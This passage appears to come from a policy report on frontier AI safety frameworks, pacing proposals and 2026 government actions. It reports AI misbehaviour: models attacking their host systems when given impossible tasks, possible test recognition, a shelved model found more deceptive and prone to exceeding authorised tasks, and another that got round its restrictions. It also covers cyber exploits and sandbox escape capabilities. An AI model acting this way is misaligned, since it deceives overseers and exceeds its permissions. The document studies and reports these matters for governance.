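Anthropic's own judgement also determines when an outside review is compulsory. The company must obtain one if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted important information. This requirement does not apply if the company decides that the model is below the threshold. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand a review anyway, which partly answers the objection.

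OpenAI also loosened its rules in April 2025. It dropped a commitment not to release any model above "medium" risk and said it might release even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and said the Critical one sounded extremely high, but OpenAI designated a model as Critical less than 17 months later.

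The companies reply that the early triggers were badly designed, and some certainly were. Anthropic's first policy used placeholder tasks to test autonomy and set a deadline that the company missed by three days while it improved its tests. Keeping such details just for consistency would not have made anyone safer. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, argues more broadly in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

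The reply is convincing for the placeholder tasks and the testing interval, but less so for the February 2026 rewrite, which changed what Anthropic promises. The company had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now presents the strictest measures as recommendations for the industry, because it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI is right that an unrealistic promise is worth little, but people outside the company had relied on that promise.

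A company could answer most of this criticism and still be able to correct its triggers. It could tighten a threshold immediately but apply a looser one only to models whose training starts after the change, so that it could not loosen the threshold for a model it had already tested. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes, and its board must approve them after consulting the Trust, but neither practice prevents the company from changing a threshold just before a model would cross it.

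Legislation may gradually reduce this freedom. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly treat company frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, covers risk tiers, external reporting of serious incidents and approval of changes to the framework itself. The company still writes most of the content, though. A critique of the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new, lower warning levels but finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

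### The US government steps in: June and July 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so 30 days is long enough for that and for some tests of cyberattacks, but far too short for a laboratory trial in biology.

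The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

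The intervention shows that a government can act within weeks if it already has a suitable power. The export rules did not tie the withdrawal to a published capability threshold or to a safeguard agreed in advance, so it was not an if-then decision in the sense described above. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still withholding information about the early-access framework. Developers therefore can't easily predict which test results would lead to another withdrawal, and outsiders can't judge whether the 19 days made anyone safer.

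OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and made the model widely available later. Its own framework had not required the delay, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, which allows release with sufficient safeguards. Unlike a withdrawal, a limited release does not take away a model that customers already rely on. It also lets the developer learn from real use before millions of people have access.

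### Astra: 28 days from warning to release

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra are much better documented. In early August, internal evaluations over a few days showed a large advance in programming and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

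A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out a Critical capability | 0 |
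| 7 August | It announces this, pauses Astra work that lacks the new security controls and monitors all use of Astra as an agent | 1 |
| 18 August | It says its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold | 12 |
| 28 August | It restarts that run | 22 |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical | 26 |
| 3 September | It begins to release Astra | 28 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model writes attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

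Confirming the capability took 26 days, but OpenAI added controls before then. This is how an if-then commitment should work when the evidence is incomplete. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused only certain reinforcement learning for two weeks, then resumed with smaller runs under stricter controls. It kept developing the model throughout.

The case for release is weaker than the case for the designation, because it depends on how well the safeguards work. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten attempts on Astra and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. The real chance should be much lower, because OpenAI has other safeguards, such as programs that detect misuse and limits on who may use the strongest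 cyber abilities. But it published no single figure for all the safeguards together.

OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, a striking improvement, although Astra might have recognised the tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the release begins with a limited set of organisations and extends to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

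### GPT-6.1 and the end of a pause

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The report came 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

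GPT-6.1 was stopped because of evidence of how the model behaved. A capability threshold alone would not have led to this decision, since GPT-6 Astra had already reached the highest level for cybersecurity and OpenAI had released it with safeguards. Triggers therefore need to cover behaviour as well as capability, even though behaviour is harder to test once models recognise that they are being tested.

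On the same day, OpenAI proposed moving the decision earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a complete argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

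Frameworks generally cover starting a pause in more detail than ending one. The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports on a literature search for conditions that must hold before a company resumes. The search found mostly phrases such as reducing risk "to an acceptable level", with "acceptable" left undefined. The main exception is a set of security levels from the research organisation RAND for protecting models against theft. The post also cites OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a model that got round its restrictions, then restored access weeks later.

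Alaga and Schuett propose a higher standard for resuming than for pausing. This would prevent a company from stopping and starting repeatedly as its test results hovered around a single threshold. Someone would still have to define how much safety is enough for each capability.

### Proposals to slow the whole field

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

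Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

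The wait is long enough for evaluators to complete an investigation like METR's at Anthropic, which took 78 days, before a new model contributes to its successor. They would need access from the first day and a way to stop the company from using the model if they found a serious problem.

The wait would slow progress by less than its length suggests, because researchers would go on working with the older model. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every four months and each one helps build the next. Even if all work stopped during the wait, a new model would take six or seven months, and progress would fall to between 57% and 67% of its former speed. A company could also avoid the rule by releasing many modest improvements, none "much stronger" than the last. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

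Dean and Larsen's limit would instead apply continuously, capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. But the amount of compute this allows would grow with the company's total. If that total increased 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide chip sales have grown, 15% of it would after two years be almost as much as all the compute the company had at the start. To remain effective, the percentage would have to fall over time, or the limit would have to apply to the absolute amount of compute. Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss would avoid this problem, but it would not restrict reinforcement learning.

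OpenAI also supports pacing in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends combining collective action by the companies with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. It promises specific proposals "soon" but gives little detail so far.

### Regulatory capture and rivals who do not join

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies ask for expensive rules because they can afford them and smaller competitors can't. This charge deserves a serious answer because the companies that would have to comply helped to shape the proposals, and a government with the power to block training could use that power to protect established firms.

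The charge applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Mandatory assessments and outside testing cost a small developer relatively more, unless the law exempts it. A waiting period mainly burdens the companies with the strongest models and gives those behind them time to catch up. But if the law compared each model only with the same company's previous one, a newcomer making rapid progress would have to wait as often as the leader. Lawmakers could prevent that by applying the wait only to models near the frontier.

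Rivals who refuse to slow down are a harder problem. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a competitor and waits three months with each generation, while the competitor never waits. If each wait set the company back a full three months, it would lose its lead after two generations. The competitor might also progress more slowly, because it would have less to learn from the leader, but probably not by as much.

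Anthropic justified its February rewrite by arguing that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. Its policy now makes some delays depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

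Google DeepMind may also consider similar models that are already public when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to an attacker. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker can use another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk. If all five reason this way, none withdraws its model and the total risk stays as high as before. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to state the absolute risk and to get explicit approval from its board and Trust when the comparison with rivals plays a major role. Only a rule that covers all five companies would remove the problem.

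### International verification

A US law would cover all American companies but not foreign ones. Twenty countries and the EU have therefore called for a UN body to verify compliance with limits on AI. The UN's existing scientific panel could not do this because it is not allowed to recommend policies and has no power to inspect.

The United States rejects global rules, and its absence would severely limit an international inspection body. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If every country except the United States took part, inspectors would have access to at most 28%, or about 18% if China also stayed out. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 82%.

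OpenAI takes a position between the two. It calls for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that means less capable models for a time. Compatible national rules would not need a UN inspectorate, but each government would have to trust the others' reports or find its own way to check them.

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries' presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always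 under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither government has announced a capability threshold, a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres.

The incident channel could be useful sooner than any of these. Hugging Face waited five days to learn whose agents had attacked it, even though both companies were in the same country. If a similar attack crossed the Pacific, the government of the country attacked might suspect the other government of ordering it. A quick message that an AI company had lost control of its agents would help prevent retaliation, if the company had noticed and told its own government.
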